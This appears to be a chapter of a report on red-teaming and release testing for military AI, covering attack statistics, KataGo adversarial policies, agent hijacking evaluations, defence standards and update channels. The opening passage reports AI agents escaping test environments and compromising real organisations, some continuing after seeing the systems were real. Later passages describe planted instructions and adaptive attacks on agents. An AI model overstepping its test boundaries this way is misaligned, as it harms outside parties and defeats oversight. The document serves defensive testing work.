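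Isolation makes a test less realistic, particularly for agents that normally search the web. The organisers can store copies of the pages an agent is likely to need and plant the hostile text in those. The copies won't include pages that nobody predicted, but a real connection would let the agent act on computers whose owners never agreed to take part.

In 2026, several AI agents under evaluation reached real outside systems. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes an AI model that escaped its test environment by July and entered another organisation's network. *July's breakout at OpenAI was far more complex than initially realized* (Croxton, 2026) reports that hundreds of agents worked together in that breakout. In other cases, testers had simply left supposedly closed networks connected to the internet. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies*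 (2026) reports that Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cyber evaluation runs and found six, in three incidents, that had compromised real organisations. That is about one run in 23,500, so a tester who watched a few hundred would probably have seen nothing wrong. The models generally mistook the real computers for part of the exercise, and some carried on after seeing evidence that the computers were real. Telling an agent to stay inside the test is therefore not enough. Organisers should block outside connections with equipment the agent can't control, try to get out themselves before the first run, and stop the exercise automatically if any traffic leaves the network.

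## Measuring and using red-team results

A red team's report usually lists some attacks that worked and some that failed. A successful attack proves that the system has a weakness, but a failed one shows only that this method, used by this team on this budget, succeeds less often than a limit the team can calculate from the number of trials.

### What a failed attack shows

Suppose the red team paints an optimised pattern on all twenty vehicles in the valley, and the drone flies 30 missions over them. The attack succeeds if headquarters follows up fewer than five vehicles, and this never happens. (All of the drone's figures here are invented.) If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no success in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

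$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

After 30 missions without a success, the bound is about 9.5%, so the pattern might still work on nearly one mission in ten. A single success in the 30 would raise the bound to 14.9%. To get the bound down to 1%, the team needs 299 missions without a success, which takes two months at five missions a day.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If the team flew its 30 missions on six days, and whether the pattern worked depended only on the light each day, it has only six independent trials and a bound of 39%. The team would learn more by spreading the missions over more days than by flying extra missions on the same six.

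### When the opponent repeats what works

Even a bound of 1% can mislead, because it describes an opponent who keeps drawing attacks at random. Suppose one arrangement of decoys and covers in 80 works on 80% of missions, and the others never work. A red team that picks a new arrangement for each mission will measure an average success rate of 1%. Real crews would try new arrangements until one worked and then keep it. Over $N$ missions, the number of successes they can expect is

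$$(1-q^{N}) + r\sum_{j=1}^{N-1}(1-q^{j})$$

Here $q = 0.99$ is the chance that a new arrangement fails on its first mission, and $r = 0.8$ is the chance that one that has worked will work again. The first term is the chance of finding a working arrangement, and the sum is the average number of missions left after finding it. For 200 missions this gives $0.87 + 0.8 \times 113.4$, or about 92 successes, compared with two at the average rate of 1%.

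The calculation assumes the crews can tell when an arrangement has worked, although their only evidence may be that they weren't attacked. But it leaves out the possibility that one crew tells the others. The red team should therefore rerun any attack that succeeds, perhaps 20 times, and report how reliable it is separately from how hard it was to find.

Repetition also helps against language models, because the same text can produce a different response each time. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tried five hijacking tasks on an agent 25 times each. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) reports that the average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% over the 25. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded. The smaller rise suggests that attacks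 on some tasks kept failing however often the testers tried. An average rate can therefore lead testers to overestimate the benefit of repetition as well as underestimate it.

### What to report

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, warn that for language models this rate is specific to one test session and may not be reproducible, and that comparing it across different applications can mislead. A commander also needs several other figures.

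Comparing an attack with a matched control, such as plain paint over the same area, helps show how much its optimised design contributes. In an invented test, a drone missed 15% of vehicles painted with an optimised pattern and 9% of those with plain paint. With 100 vehicles in each group, the 95% interval for the six-point difference runs from about −3 to 15 points, so the test can't show that the optimised pattern adds anything. The team would need about 460 vehicles per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. Controls are also useful outside vision. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an attacker blocks some of the moves open to programs that play simplified poker, and the control blocks moves at random in the same number of situations. In one series of games, the attack took about 5,000 rounds to reach its full effect, so a short test would have understated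 the harm.

Effort to first success covers the attempts, days and money a team spends before an attack works. The figure should include teams that never succeed. If three teams succeed after two, five and nine days and two others give up after ten, the successful teams average 5.3 days, but the median for all five is nine.

Red-team results need a separate line for the effect on the mission because successful attacks differ so much in their consequences. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom, and CAISI recommends giving the success rate for each task as well as the average. For the tool that summarises reports, a planted instruction that removes a river crossing from the page should count for more than one that only changes the wording.

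Variation between runs can matter more than the average. A disguise that hides an average of 15% of vehicles from a drone might hide 5% on eight days and 55% on two days of low sun. An opponent who can wait for low sun can then hide more than half of the vehicles.

Finally, the report should give the attack success rate after repair, with the attacker free to adapt to the repair. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) shows a fair way to measure this for a guard that protects AI agents. The researchers reran their original attack process against the finished guard, with the same number of samples and rounds of refinement. The success rate fell from 43.3% to 8.3% for attacks on privacy and data flows, but only from 53.3% to 43.3% in another class of risk. An average over all classes would have hidden how little the guard helped in the second class.

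Reports should also define "adaptive attack". *PIPETTE* (2026) points out that machine-learning researchers use the term for an attack by someone who knows the defence, while security specialists use it for one that the attacker improves through repeated tries. A test can include only one of these, but an opponent who has captured a drone can both learn its defence and improve an attack through repeated tries.

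### How KataGo lost to weak players

The Go program KataGo is a clear example of strong average performance without robustness. It learned by playing against itself and is far better than any human. Go should also favour the defender, because an opponent can only place a stone or pass, and both players see the whole board.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo without learning to play Go well. Each program practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query it on any position but could not read its parameters. When KataGo chose its moves without searching ahead, the first program won 99.9% of its games by luring KataGo into passing too early. Training that program took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

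The team then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. The attack lost all 1,000 games against the repaired program, which puts its success rate below 0.3% at 95% confidence. When the team trained a new attack against the repaired program, that attack won all 1,048 games, which puts its success rate above 99.7% at the same confidence. Both bounds are correct, but each applies only to the attack that was tested.

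The new attack led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured it. Searching ahead did not prevent this. The attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, more than it needs to beat the best humans, and 72% of 50 games at ten million steps, which take over an hour per move. For most of a losing game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture. Human amateurs could still beat the attacking program. One member of the team, an expert player, learned the method from the program's games and won more than 90% of the time against a top-ranked KataGo bot, without help from a computer.

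KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the retrained program beat the original attack in 1,882 of 2,000 games even without searching ahead, according to the project website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. But after further training against the new version, the attack won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 search steps.

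Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) followed up by testing three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was later versions of KataGo that had trained on more attack positions. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a way to win and KataGo then trained against it. The third was a Go program they built on a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case the usual type caused the weakness. The table compares results against old and new attacks, including those on the two earlier repairs.

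| Repair | Wins by an attack known beforehand | Wins by a newly trained attack | Search steps per move against the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing | 0% | 100% | None |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2023 | 0% of 50 games | 47% | 4,096 |
| Nine rounds of attack and training | A few per cent | 81% | 512 |
| Different type of network | 2.5% | 78% | 65,536 |

The December 2023 version had more than twice as much training on attack positions as the May version, but it lost 91% of games at 512 search steps to an attack that did not involve rings. In that attack, the December version gave away two stones for no benefit, and the attacker used them to revive a dead group. *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary, reports that a new ring attack also won 65% of games against this version at 4,096 steps, but only 27% at 65,536. The developers then added examples of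 both attacks to the training. The next version, from May 2024, lost 56% of games to another ring attack, even at 65,536 steps.

The repairs made attacks harder. The attack that won 81% of games after the nine rounds won only 4% when KataGo used 4,096 search steps, although another won 42% at 65,536. But the 81% attack still needed less than 5% of the computing power spent on training the program it beat. Within the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training against them, so the defenders ran short of new attacks to learn from. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power, and suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program robust.

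Later work has not settled the matter. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, mixed the two types of network and cut the original ring attack's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. Their program recognises rings better, but they did not train a new attack against it, so the figure belongs with the known attacks in the table. Their margin of error of about three percentage points would be right for 720 independent games, but it is too narrow here because the games were 30 repeats from each of 24 openings.

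Language models show the same gap between old and new attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

The Go results apply only partly to the drone. The attackers could play unlimited games against an exact copy, while the drone's opponent gets that much practice only by capturing or stealing the detector. Nasr and colleagues also deliberately gave their attackers large computing budgets to find out whether a defence worked at all. They did not set out to measure how much effort it took to defeat, which a military buyer also needs to know. On the other hand, KataGo had complete information about the board, while the drone has to work through mud and fog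 with an incomplete view. KataGo's record is a good reason to distrust any repair that developers have tested only against the attack that prompted it.

### Attacks held back from training

A retrained detector can get a good score by learning only the disguises in its training data. To find out whether it has learned anything more general, the red team can withhold some attacks from the developers and use them only after retraining. The table shows invented miss rates for disguised vehicles on open ground. The disguises hide some of the vehicles' heat as well as their shape.

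| Test | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 2% | 3% |
| Disguises used in the retraining | 30% | 5% |
| Disguises held back | 30% | 26% |
| New disguise designed against the retrained detector | Not applicable | 28% |

The miss rate fell by 25 percentage points on familiar disguises but by only 4 on unfamiliar ones, so 16% of the improvement carried over. A report that gave only the second row would make the detector look almost fixed.

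The team should hold back whole types of disguise from training, such as every net or every tarpaulin, and test the detector on those. If the team photographs one net 200 times and holds back only 50 of the pictures, the detector will probably do well on them because it has already seen that net, and the test will show little about other disguises. The team should also count types of disguise rather than vehicles when judging the evidence, because 200 vehicles under two kinds of cover are closer to two trials than to 200.

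Attackers can also tailor an attack too closely to the tasks they develop it on. CAISI and the UK's AISI used some of an agent's tasks to develop new attacks, then measured success on others. Success rose from 11% for the strongest existing attack to 81% for the strongest new one. Because the test tasks weren't used in development, the increase can't come from tailoring the attack to them.

Teams can also borrow attacks developed against other systems. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat the more robust language models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. Attacks that beat a robust model are therefore better to hold back for testing. If the team borrows only attacks that beat a weak model, a low success rate may be due more to weak attacks than to a robust tool.

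Held-back attacks become less useful as a test once the developers have seen the results and retrained, because those attacks are now familiar. They also lose value, more slowly, if the developers build ten versions and choose the one with the best held-back score, because part of that score will be luck. The team needs new attacks for each major repair and should save some for a single final test. Tseng and colleagues did something similar by training extra attackers separately from the nine rounds, without access to the intermediate versions of KataGo.

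Held-back attacks test whether a repair generalises, but they cannot replace adaptive attacks. The team chose them before the repair existed, so they don't show what an opponent who knows about the repair could do. The last row of the table covers that. Automated attackers may reduce the work both tests require. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a system that trains language models against an attacking model that improves along with them. The paper measures progress on attacks both like and unlike those used in training, but still calls robustness "far from solved".

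### Choosing a response

The cause of a failure may call for a response other than retraining, which developers often think of first because it is the response they control. The table lists several findings about the drone, with a reasonable response to each and a test of whether the response worked.

| Finding | Response | Test of the response |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses vehicles with cargo and tarpaulins | Retrain | Use types of cargo and cover held back from training |
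| Painted vehicles escape the camera and warm ground hides them from the thermal sensor | Add a radar | Combine paint with measures against radar |
| Branches hide 31% of vehicles along the tree line from both sensors | Narrow the operating envelope | Check whether staff still treat an empty tree line as clear |
| Decoys use up the ten follow-ups | Change tactics | Let the opponent learn the new rule for choosing follow-ups |
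| The optimised pattern costs $60,000 and spares almost no vehicles | Accept the risk | Check the cost and effect again in six months |

The time an opponent needs to adapt can reverse the order of the options. In the threat model, crews found an answer to a new detector in four days, and developers released a version every 90 days. Retraining lowers the miss rate for disguised vehicles by 25 points for those four days. After that, the crews switch to the new disguise, which the drone misses 28% of the time, so the gain shrinks to two points. The average gain over the 90 days is

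$$\frac{4 \times 25 + 86 \times 2}{90} \approx 3 \text{ percentage points}$$

Suppose that flying past each site a second time from another side lowers the miss rate by ten points, and that the crews cannot quickly counter it. Retraining would look better in a test on the day after the repair, but the second pass would bring three times the benefit over the whole period. The second pass uses more battery power, so the drone covers less ground, and headquarters has to decide whether the lower miss rate justifies the lost coverage. Retraining still makes sense if it is cheap or if the crews adapt slowly. However, retraining raised the miss rate for undisguised vehicles from 2% to 3%, which matters if most vehicles carry no disguise.

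Adding a sensor usually stays effective longer than retraining because the opponent has to hide something different and may need new equipment to do it. But it is the slowest response, and it adds weight, power use and another input to jam. Before buying a sensor, the team should use the recorded missions to check how many of the missed vehicles it could have detected.

Narrowing the operating envelope is tempting because it is quick and takes the developers almost no work. Excluding the tree line from the drone's claimed performance makes the claim accurate, but the opponent can still park there. The change helps only if headquarters acts on it, for example by sending a foot patrol or by marking the tree line "not searched" on the map instead of leaving it blank. If most of the opponent's vehicles are already under the trees, a drone with that limit may no longer be worth flying.

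A change of tactics can work within days. For example, reserving some follow-ups for detections made by only one sensor needs no new software. But people have to remember new tactics under pressure, so the second attack has to test ordinary crews who learned the new rule in the normal way, not the staff who wrote it.

Accepting a risk is legitimate when the opponent would lose more than it gained from the attack, or when every repair would do more harm than the attack. The person who accepts it should have authority over the mission, not just the software, because their troops will suffer if the judgement is wrong. The record should include the event that would reopen the decision. For the pattern, that event might be the capture of a drone, or the arrival of a second aircraft that let headquarters follow up every detection. With the second aircraft, each time the pattern hid a vehicle, headquarters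 would miss one it could otherwise have found.

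## Testing for release and after every change

Every repair produces a new version of the system that somebody has to decide whether to install. US manuals describe how to test a military AI system before its first release and after later changes. The Pentagon's leaders want new models in use within weeks, which leaves less time for those tests.

### What the manuals ask for

The Department of Defense's manual *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (DoDM 5000.101, 2024) sets the main rules for operational tests of AI. It divides the data into four sets. Developers train the model on the first and adjust its settings with the second. They share the third with the testers so that both groups measure the model in the same way. Only the testers hold the fourth, the independent test set, which must not repeat any example from the others. The independent set must also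 include conditions missing from the training data, and it should grow over time.

For the reconnaissance drone, the shared set would be the 1,000 vehicles on open ground and along tree lines. The independent set might add vehicles under nets, in snow or beside wrecks. Testers build the independent set from existing planning scenarios, so it won't include the opponent's newest method until someone adds it.

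The manual also requires survivability tests to include evasion, data poisoning, information extraction and other attacks on AI. It doesn't specify how many attacks to try or what result is good enough, so a programme could comply by testing only a very weak attack. The manual is more specific about the complete system, where testers must check whether shrinking the model for a smaller processor has changed its behaviour, and whether users can tell when the system has left its operating envelope.

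For developmental testing, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends repeated rounds of adversarial testing, in which the simulated opponent's methods change as testers learn more about the system. It warns that testers may wrongly predict how a real opponent will behave. It also describes runtime verification, in which software checks the system's behaviour against written rules during operation. A small separate program could confirm that the drone stays inside its permitted area and above a minimum height, but not that it has found every vehicle, because the true number of vehicles isn't available on board.

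According to the guidebook, complete testing before release is often impossible, partly because many of the worst failures are rare. It therefore calls for testing to continue after the armed forces have accepted a system, with constant monitoring and red teams that attack the fielded version. It also describes a neural network that was to control an uncrewed aircraft. After the team had completed the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews, but before any test flight, experts analysed how control by people and software could go wrong. They found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight test procedures. It is not known how many of those issues would have caused an accident.

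The newest of the three documents is the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), in force since February. It requires cyber tests before every decision to let a system connect to military networks and operate there. Testers have to reassess the risks after new software releases, new components or a change of mission. They must also do so when new methods of attack appear, even if nobody has changed the drone. After a repair, testers check that the fix hasn't opened another weakness. They also try to exploit several weaknesses at once and evaluate the draft procedures for installing updates. Programmes must keep a realistic test environment, such as a laboratory copy of the hardware, for as long as the system is in service, which saves setting one up before each new round of tests.

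### Which systems the rules cover

The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, which has entries up to 10 July 2026, lists both manuals with no changes. The guidebook was never binding. The three documents apply very differently to the drone and to the staff tool that summarizes 300 reports a day.

| Document | Status | Reconnaissance drone | Report summariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI test manual, December 2024 | Official procedure, listed in July 2026 | Covered | Excluded as generative AI |
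| Guidebook on autonomous systems, September 2025 | Advice | Covered | Excluded as a decision aid that doesn't act physically |
| Cyber test manual, February 2026 | Official procedure, listed in July 2026 | Covered | Covered |

The Department of Defense left generative AI out of the AI manual until test procedures for it mature. General policy on operational testing presumably still applies to the summariser, and the cyber manual certainly does, but neither gives testers a way to measure how often the tool leaves a river crossing off the commander's page. The AI manual also excludes reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. If a drone's detector learned from labelled images but its flight software learned by practising in a simulator, the manual covers only the detector.

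Leaving out generative AI was reasonable in 2024, but it is harder to defend now that commercial language models are the systems the Pentagon most wants to field quickly.

### The pressure for speed

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 set a target of making new frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, available to the armed forces within 30 days of their public release. It also created a board that can waive requirements. The board can probably waive those in the department's own manuals, but not tests that Congress has written into law.

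In June the White House memorandum NSPM-11 told national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) reads it as a decisive shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. That describes the emphasis fairly, but the memorandum also calls for rigorous testing. It gave officials 120 days, until early October, to submit standard test methods for review, and it asked for plans for an AI test range if Congress provides the money. Fast adoption is easier to carry out than the testing, because agencies can buy a new model at once but the test methods and the range still have to be created.

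The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company or opponent can materially modify a system on which the forces depend without the government's knowledge and approval. If a supplier needs approval for each new version, testers could use the approval process as an occasion to repeat the tests.

Reusing software is another way to deliver it faster, and the Department of War promotes this in *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September. Reuse can save testing if the second programme uses the software in the same way as the first, but it also carries over any flaw that the first programme missed.

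Meanwhile the Pentagon has fewer people to review the tests. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its operational test office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. The armed services' own test agencies fly the drones, while the office reviews the plans for programmes on its oversight list and approves any departures from the AI manual. If a programme on that list went from one release a year to eight, the office would have eight times as much to read for that programme, with about half the staff.

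The operational test office's independence also matters. The division of duties in the Department of War's cyber manual shows that the Pentagon's chief AI officer works under the technology chief, Emil Michael, who approved the manual and whose office also oversees developmental testing. The operational test office is outside this reporting chain. Shared tools could relieve it of some routine work. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, has a project on evaluating AI. Tests that many programmes can reuse would be most valuable where reviewers are scarce.

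### Delay costs lives, and so do failures

Supporters of faster release have a strong argument, because people can also die when a system arrives late. If a better detector would prevent one death a month among convoy crews (an invented figure), a test programme that takes three months longer leads to three more deaths, which won't appear in a test report. In the meantime, troops go on using the old version, which the opponent may already know how to beat.

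Fielding also reveals faults that testing can't. Take a fault that affects one flight in 2,000. A programme of 300 test flights has only a 14% chance of seeing it even once. A fleet of 200 drones that each fly five missions a day would meet it about every two days. (These figures are invented, as are all those for the drone in the rest of this section.)

When a faulty release reaches the fleet, soldiers discover the fault while they are relying on their drones, and they remember it. They may react like the fighter pilot in DARPA's test, who switched off his AI assistant. A better version can't save lives if nobody switches it on. A unit that has lost people because of a bad release may refuse the next few, even if developers repair the software within weeks.

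Which argument is stronger depends largely on how much harm a faulty version does each day and how quickly somebody notices and removes it.

### How long the drone stays exposed

Assume that the opponent changes method every 90 days. These crews are slower than the ones in the threat model, who needed only four days, perhaps because each new method requires equipment from a factory. The drone's developers take 10 days to detect the change and 35 to repair the detector, test it and install it. The drone is therefore exposed for

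$$\frac{10 + 35}{90} = 50\%$$

of the time. If the developers cut the 35 days to 14, the share falls to

$$\frac{10 + 14}{90} \approx 27\%$$

A team might cut a 35-day update to 14 days without dropping any tests. Suppose the 35 days include 8 for collecting images and retraining, 20 for running tests one after another, and 7 for approval and installation. If staff label new images every day, the first step takes 5 days. Testing takes 6 days if the tests run side by side in a permanent laboratory, and the last step takes 3 if an approving officer is on call.

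The cruder way to reach 14 days is to speed up retraining and approval in the same way, keep running the tests one after another, and skip all but 6 of their 20 days. Suppose that one release in five then turns out to be faulty. It stays in use for ten days before anyone notices, and the developers go back to the old version and spend another 14 days on the repair. Count the harm on an ordinary exposed day as 1 and on a day with the faulty version as $h$. The average harm in each 90-day cycle is

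$$24 + 0.2\,(10h + 14)$$

compared with 45 for the slow process, if its full tests catch every faulty version. The two are equal when $h$ is about 9. For an unarmed drone whose worst fault is to miss more vehicles, a faulty day is unlikely to be nine times as bad as an exposed one, so even the crude method comes out ahead. An armed drone that attacks the wrong vehicles could easily exceed that limit.

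If somebody notices the fault after one day instead of ten, the limit rises from 9 to 91, so fast detection makes quick releases much safer. But this calculation leaves out the crews' trust in the drone. If crews refuse to fly it for 60 days after each faulty release, they lose an average of 12 days per cycle, more than half of the 21 exposed days that the faster process saves. A day without a drone is also usually worse than a day with one that misses disguised vehicles.

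The faster process helps little against the four-day crews, who respond to each release instead of following a calendar. The drone is safe for 4 days and then exposed for 45, so it is exposed 92% of the time. The faster process reduces this only to 86%. The second pass from another side is still the better use of the developers' effort.

### Which tests to repeat

Repeating every test after every change would lengthen the 35 days again, but repeating only the test that the old version failed would miss whatever the repair broke. Regression testing means repeating old tests after a change, and how much testers need depends on what changed.

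| Change | Repeat | Can usually wait |
|---|---|---|
| Developers retrain the detector | All image tests, known attacks, a new attack that adapts to the repair, a few flights | Jamming tests |
| Developers shrink the same detector for a new processor | All image tests on the final file, speed and heat | New attacks on the detector |
| New radio software | Jamming, lost link, fallback mode | Image tests, if the drone itself runs the detector |
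| The supplier replaces the summariser's language model | Everything, including trials with staff | Nothing |
| Headquarters starts using the summaries to build target lists | Trials with staff, planted reports, limits on permissions | Tests of speed |
| The opponent has a new method | That method, alone and combined with older ones | Tests of anything the method can't affect |

The language model has the longest list because a change to it can affect any answer. Nobody can show that a new language model treats place names as the old one did, whereas engineers can show that new radio software does not affect the detector. The extra testing is hard to fit into a 30-day target. Automated tests can put thousands of reports through the tool in a day, but a two-week trial with staff takes nearly half of the 30 days, so the scenarios and the people have to be ready before the model comes out. The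 change in the fifth row is easy to overlook because no developer made it and no new version appears in any log.

Testers should compare versions case by case as well as on average. The original detector missed 50 of the 1,000 test vehicles. If a new one misses 45, it may have found 35 vehicles that the original missed but missed 30 that the original found. If most of those 30 are white vans, and the opponent has plenty of white vans, the new detector is worse against that opponent despite missing fewer vehicles in the test.

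The Department of Defense manual supports this kind of comparison by requiring test plans to identify how performance has changed and how the changes relate to earlier tests. Plans must also state when and how often developers retrain the model, including during the tests, because otherwise the version that passes may not be the one that testers examined earlier.

### Releasing in stages

A staged release limits the damage from whatever the tests missed. In the first stage, the new detector can process images from real missions while crews see only the old one's results. Staff then review the cases where the two disagree. If the drone's processor can't run both, a computer on the ground can run the new detector on the recordings after landing.

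Next, one unit flies the new version. If 10 of the 200 drones carry it for two days, they make 100 flights. A fault that affects one flight in 20 has a 99% chance of appearing, but the one-in-2,000 fault has only a 5% chance. Two days are therefore enough to catch a gross failure. Waiting for the rare fault would take weeks, and the extra days of exposure would outweigh the benefit of finding it.

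If the first unit to receive a new detector is far from the front, it is less likely to lose a drone, and the detector with it, before the rest of the fleet has benefited. But it also sees fewer of the opponent's vehicles, so testers learn less from the trial. While the fleet uses both the old and new versions, a pattern designed to defeat one may not work on the other.

### Monitoring and rolling back

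The manual requires a plan for monitoring the system in use and promptly detecting changes in the incoming data. This is difficult for a detector because its records don't show the vehicles it missed. Its confidence is also a poor guide to whether it is wrong, as KataGo's was.

Monitoring therefore needs information from sources other than the drone. Patrols and other aircraft might locate four vehicles a day that the drone has flown over, or 40 in ten days. If the drone normally misses 5% of vehicles, it should miss about two of these, but it should miss about twelve if a new disguise has raised the rate to 30%. An alarm triggered by six or more misses in ten days would catch the change 99% of the time and give a false alarm in 1.4% of ten-day periods, or about once in two years.

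That is why detection takes ten days in the example. If headquarters could check eight vehicles a day, it would have the same evidence in five days, and the drone's exposure would fall from 27% to 21% without any change to the tests. The alarm responds only to the average, so an opponent who uses the new disguise on only three missile launchers a month will probably never trigger it.

When a new version fails, the quickest response is to roll back to an earlier one. The Department of Defense manual requires testers to support rolling back, or switching to a safer mode, when a fielded system performs badly. Rolling back works only if somebody has kept the old version, the other software still accepts its output and crews remember how it behaves. The team should practise it before release and time it with ordinary crews. If the opponent has also beaten the old version, it may be better to turn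 the detector off and have people watch the video. With a language model on a supplier's servers, rolling back also depends on the supplier still offering the old model.

### What large suppliers might have to report

A US Senate bill would give the Pentagon another source of warning. According to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), it would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to other conditions. These companies would have to report serious incidents, such as the theft of a model's learned settings, within 72 hours of discovery. They would have to report a weakness or worrying behaviour within seven days of discovering that it is material. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that the information they had given was still accurate.

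Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand sponsored the bill, which was still a proposal on 8 October 2026. Congress had already received related proposals in June. Gillibrand introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026), on secure and accountable military use of AI, which went to the Armed Services Committee. An amendment posted by the House Rules Committee (2026) would have the Pentagon issue voluntary guidance to AI contractors on insider threats.

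The 72-hour rule looks like the most useful part of the Senate bill. An opponent who steals a model has full knowledge of it, and with a prompt report the team would know to redo its threat model before the new patterns appear. The seven-day rule is weaker, because the company itself judges when a problem has become material. The bill requires reports rather than tests, and the $100 million threshold would leave out a small contractor that makes only the drone's detector.

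### Attacks on the update channel

Faster releases depend on an update channel, the route by which new software reaches the drones. An opponent who gained control of it could replace the detector in the whole fleet, which would help them far more than any paint scheme. The Department of War manual therefore requires testers to reassess software distribution channels whenever those channels change.

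An opponent can benefit without installing anything, by blocking an update so that the drones stay on a version it already knows how to beat. It can also force a rollback to such a version, perhaps by making a good new version look faulty. Repairs give the opponent another opening, because developers who retrain in five days on images from recent flights have little time to check whether some of the scenes were staged.

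Signatures stop most false updates, as long as no single person can use the signing key alone. The drone should also check the version number and accept an older version only if it is on a short list that the team keeps up to date. Once the opponent can reliably beat a version, the team should take it off the list, even though that leaves fewer versions to go back to. A person, rather than an automatic alarm, should order any rollback of the whole fleet. Before installation, testers should confirm that the file going to the drones is identical to the one they tested. Staged release also helps, because if a malicious update reaches ten drones first, the team has a chance to save the other 190.

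Most programmes have a quicker procedure for urgent updates, with fewer signatures and shorter tests. An opponent who can cause an emergency can therefore choose when the developers use that procedure. The team can shorten the flight trials for an urgent update, but it should never skip checking who signed the file and whether it is the same file that passed the tests.

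## Building the assurance case under software standards

Whoever approves the drone for use needs reasons to believe that its test results will hold in the valley. Engineers have long provided such reasons by following standards for software, safety and network security. These standards still suit most of the drone's parts, but their assumptions fail for a learned detector facing an opponent. An assurance case can cover part of what the standards leave out, provided it is written for a specified opponent.

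### What the established standards certify

DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011, sets out how to develop software for civil aircraft, and armed forces often use it too. Developers give the software a level based on the worst result of a failure, from A for a crash to E for no effect on safety. The level determines how many objectives they must meet, from 26 at level D to 71 at level A. Developers write detailed requirements, link each one to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and justify any code that has no requirement. At level C the tests must also run every statement, and at level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Meeting the objectives shows that the team built what it specified, with care that matched the danger, but it doesn't give a failure rate.

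Under MIL-STD-882, the Pentagon's standard for system safety, engineers list the conditions that could lead to harm ("hazards"), rate the severity and probability of each resulting accident (a "mishap"), and combine the two ratings into a risk level. They remove the hazard if they can, and otherwise add safety devices, warnings or training. An official then accepts the remaining risk, and higher risks need a more senior official. Engineers can rarely tell from past data how likely a software function is to fail, so the standard classifies software by how much control it has over a hazard. It requires more analysis and testing for software that has more control or could contribute to a more severe mishap.

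A military system also needs an authorisation to operate before it connects to a network. Under the Pentagon's Risk Management Framework, the team rates how much damage a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do, and selects controls such as access rules and logging from a NIST catalogue. Assessors check the controls, and an official accepts the remaining risk, often for up to three years. In September 2025 the Department of War announced a replacement with more automation and continuous monitoring. Congress has since required officials who authorise cloud services to meet timelines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

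### Where the assumptions fail

DO-178C works best when developers can write complete requirements. Nobody can break the requirement "find vehicles" down into rules for every camouflage net, shadow and viewing angle. Training replaces those rules with millions of numbers, and no engineer can link a particular number to a requirement. Measures of code coverage also lose most of their meaning, because a detector runs much the same code on every image. A photograph of an empty field may exercise nearly all of that code, even if no test has included a vehicle.

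The standards also assume that approved software will keep behaving as it did in tests. A detector that doesn't learn during use meets this condition in a narrow sense, because the same image always produces the same bounding boxes. But the opponent can change the images, for example by moving vehicles under trees, and an approval tied to a version number remains in force even if the detector then misses them.

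Safety engineers mostly deal with failures that nobody is trying to cause, whereas an opponent looks for a system's weakest point. Suppose a certain arrangement of lights makes the drone's landing software mistake a road for its landing strip. By chance, one drone in 10,000 would meet this arrangement during its service life. (The drone's figures in this section are invented.) Because people on the road could die, MIL-STD-882 would rate the mishap's severity as catastrophic and its probability as remote, which makes the risk "serious". An opponent who discovers the arrangement can lay it out every night. The mishap is then frequent and the risk "high", even though the software is the same.

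Backup systems have a similar problem, since one jammer can make two navigation sources fail together, however rarely that would happen by chance.

Network security assumes an intelligent opponent, but usually one who needs unauthorised access. A vehicle crew can fool a drone without such access by painting the vehicle's roof. The drone's camera, software and radio all work as approved, and the logs show nothing unusual.

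The old standards remain useful where their assumptions hold, as they do for the drone's flight controls, its signature check and the small program that keeps it inside the permitted area. Engineers can write down and trace the requirements for all three. The detector, and the way headquarters uses its reports, need an assurance case.

### A case for the drone

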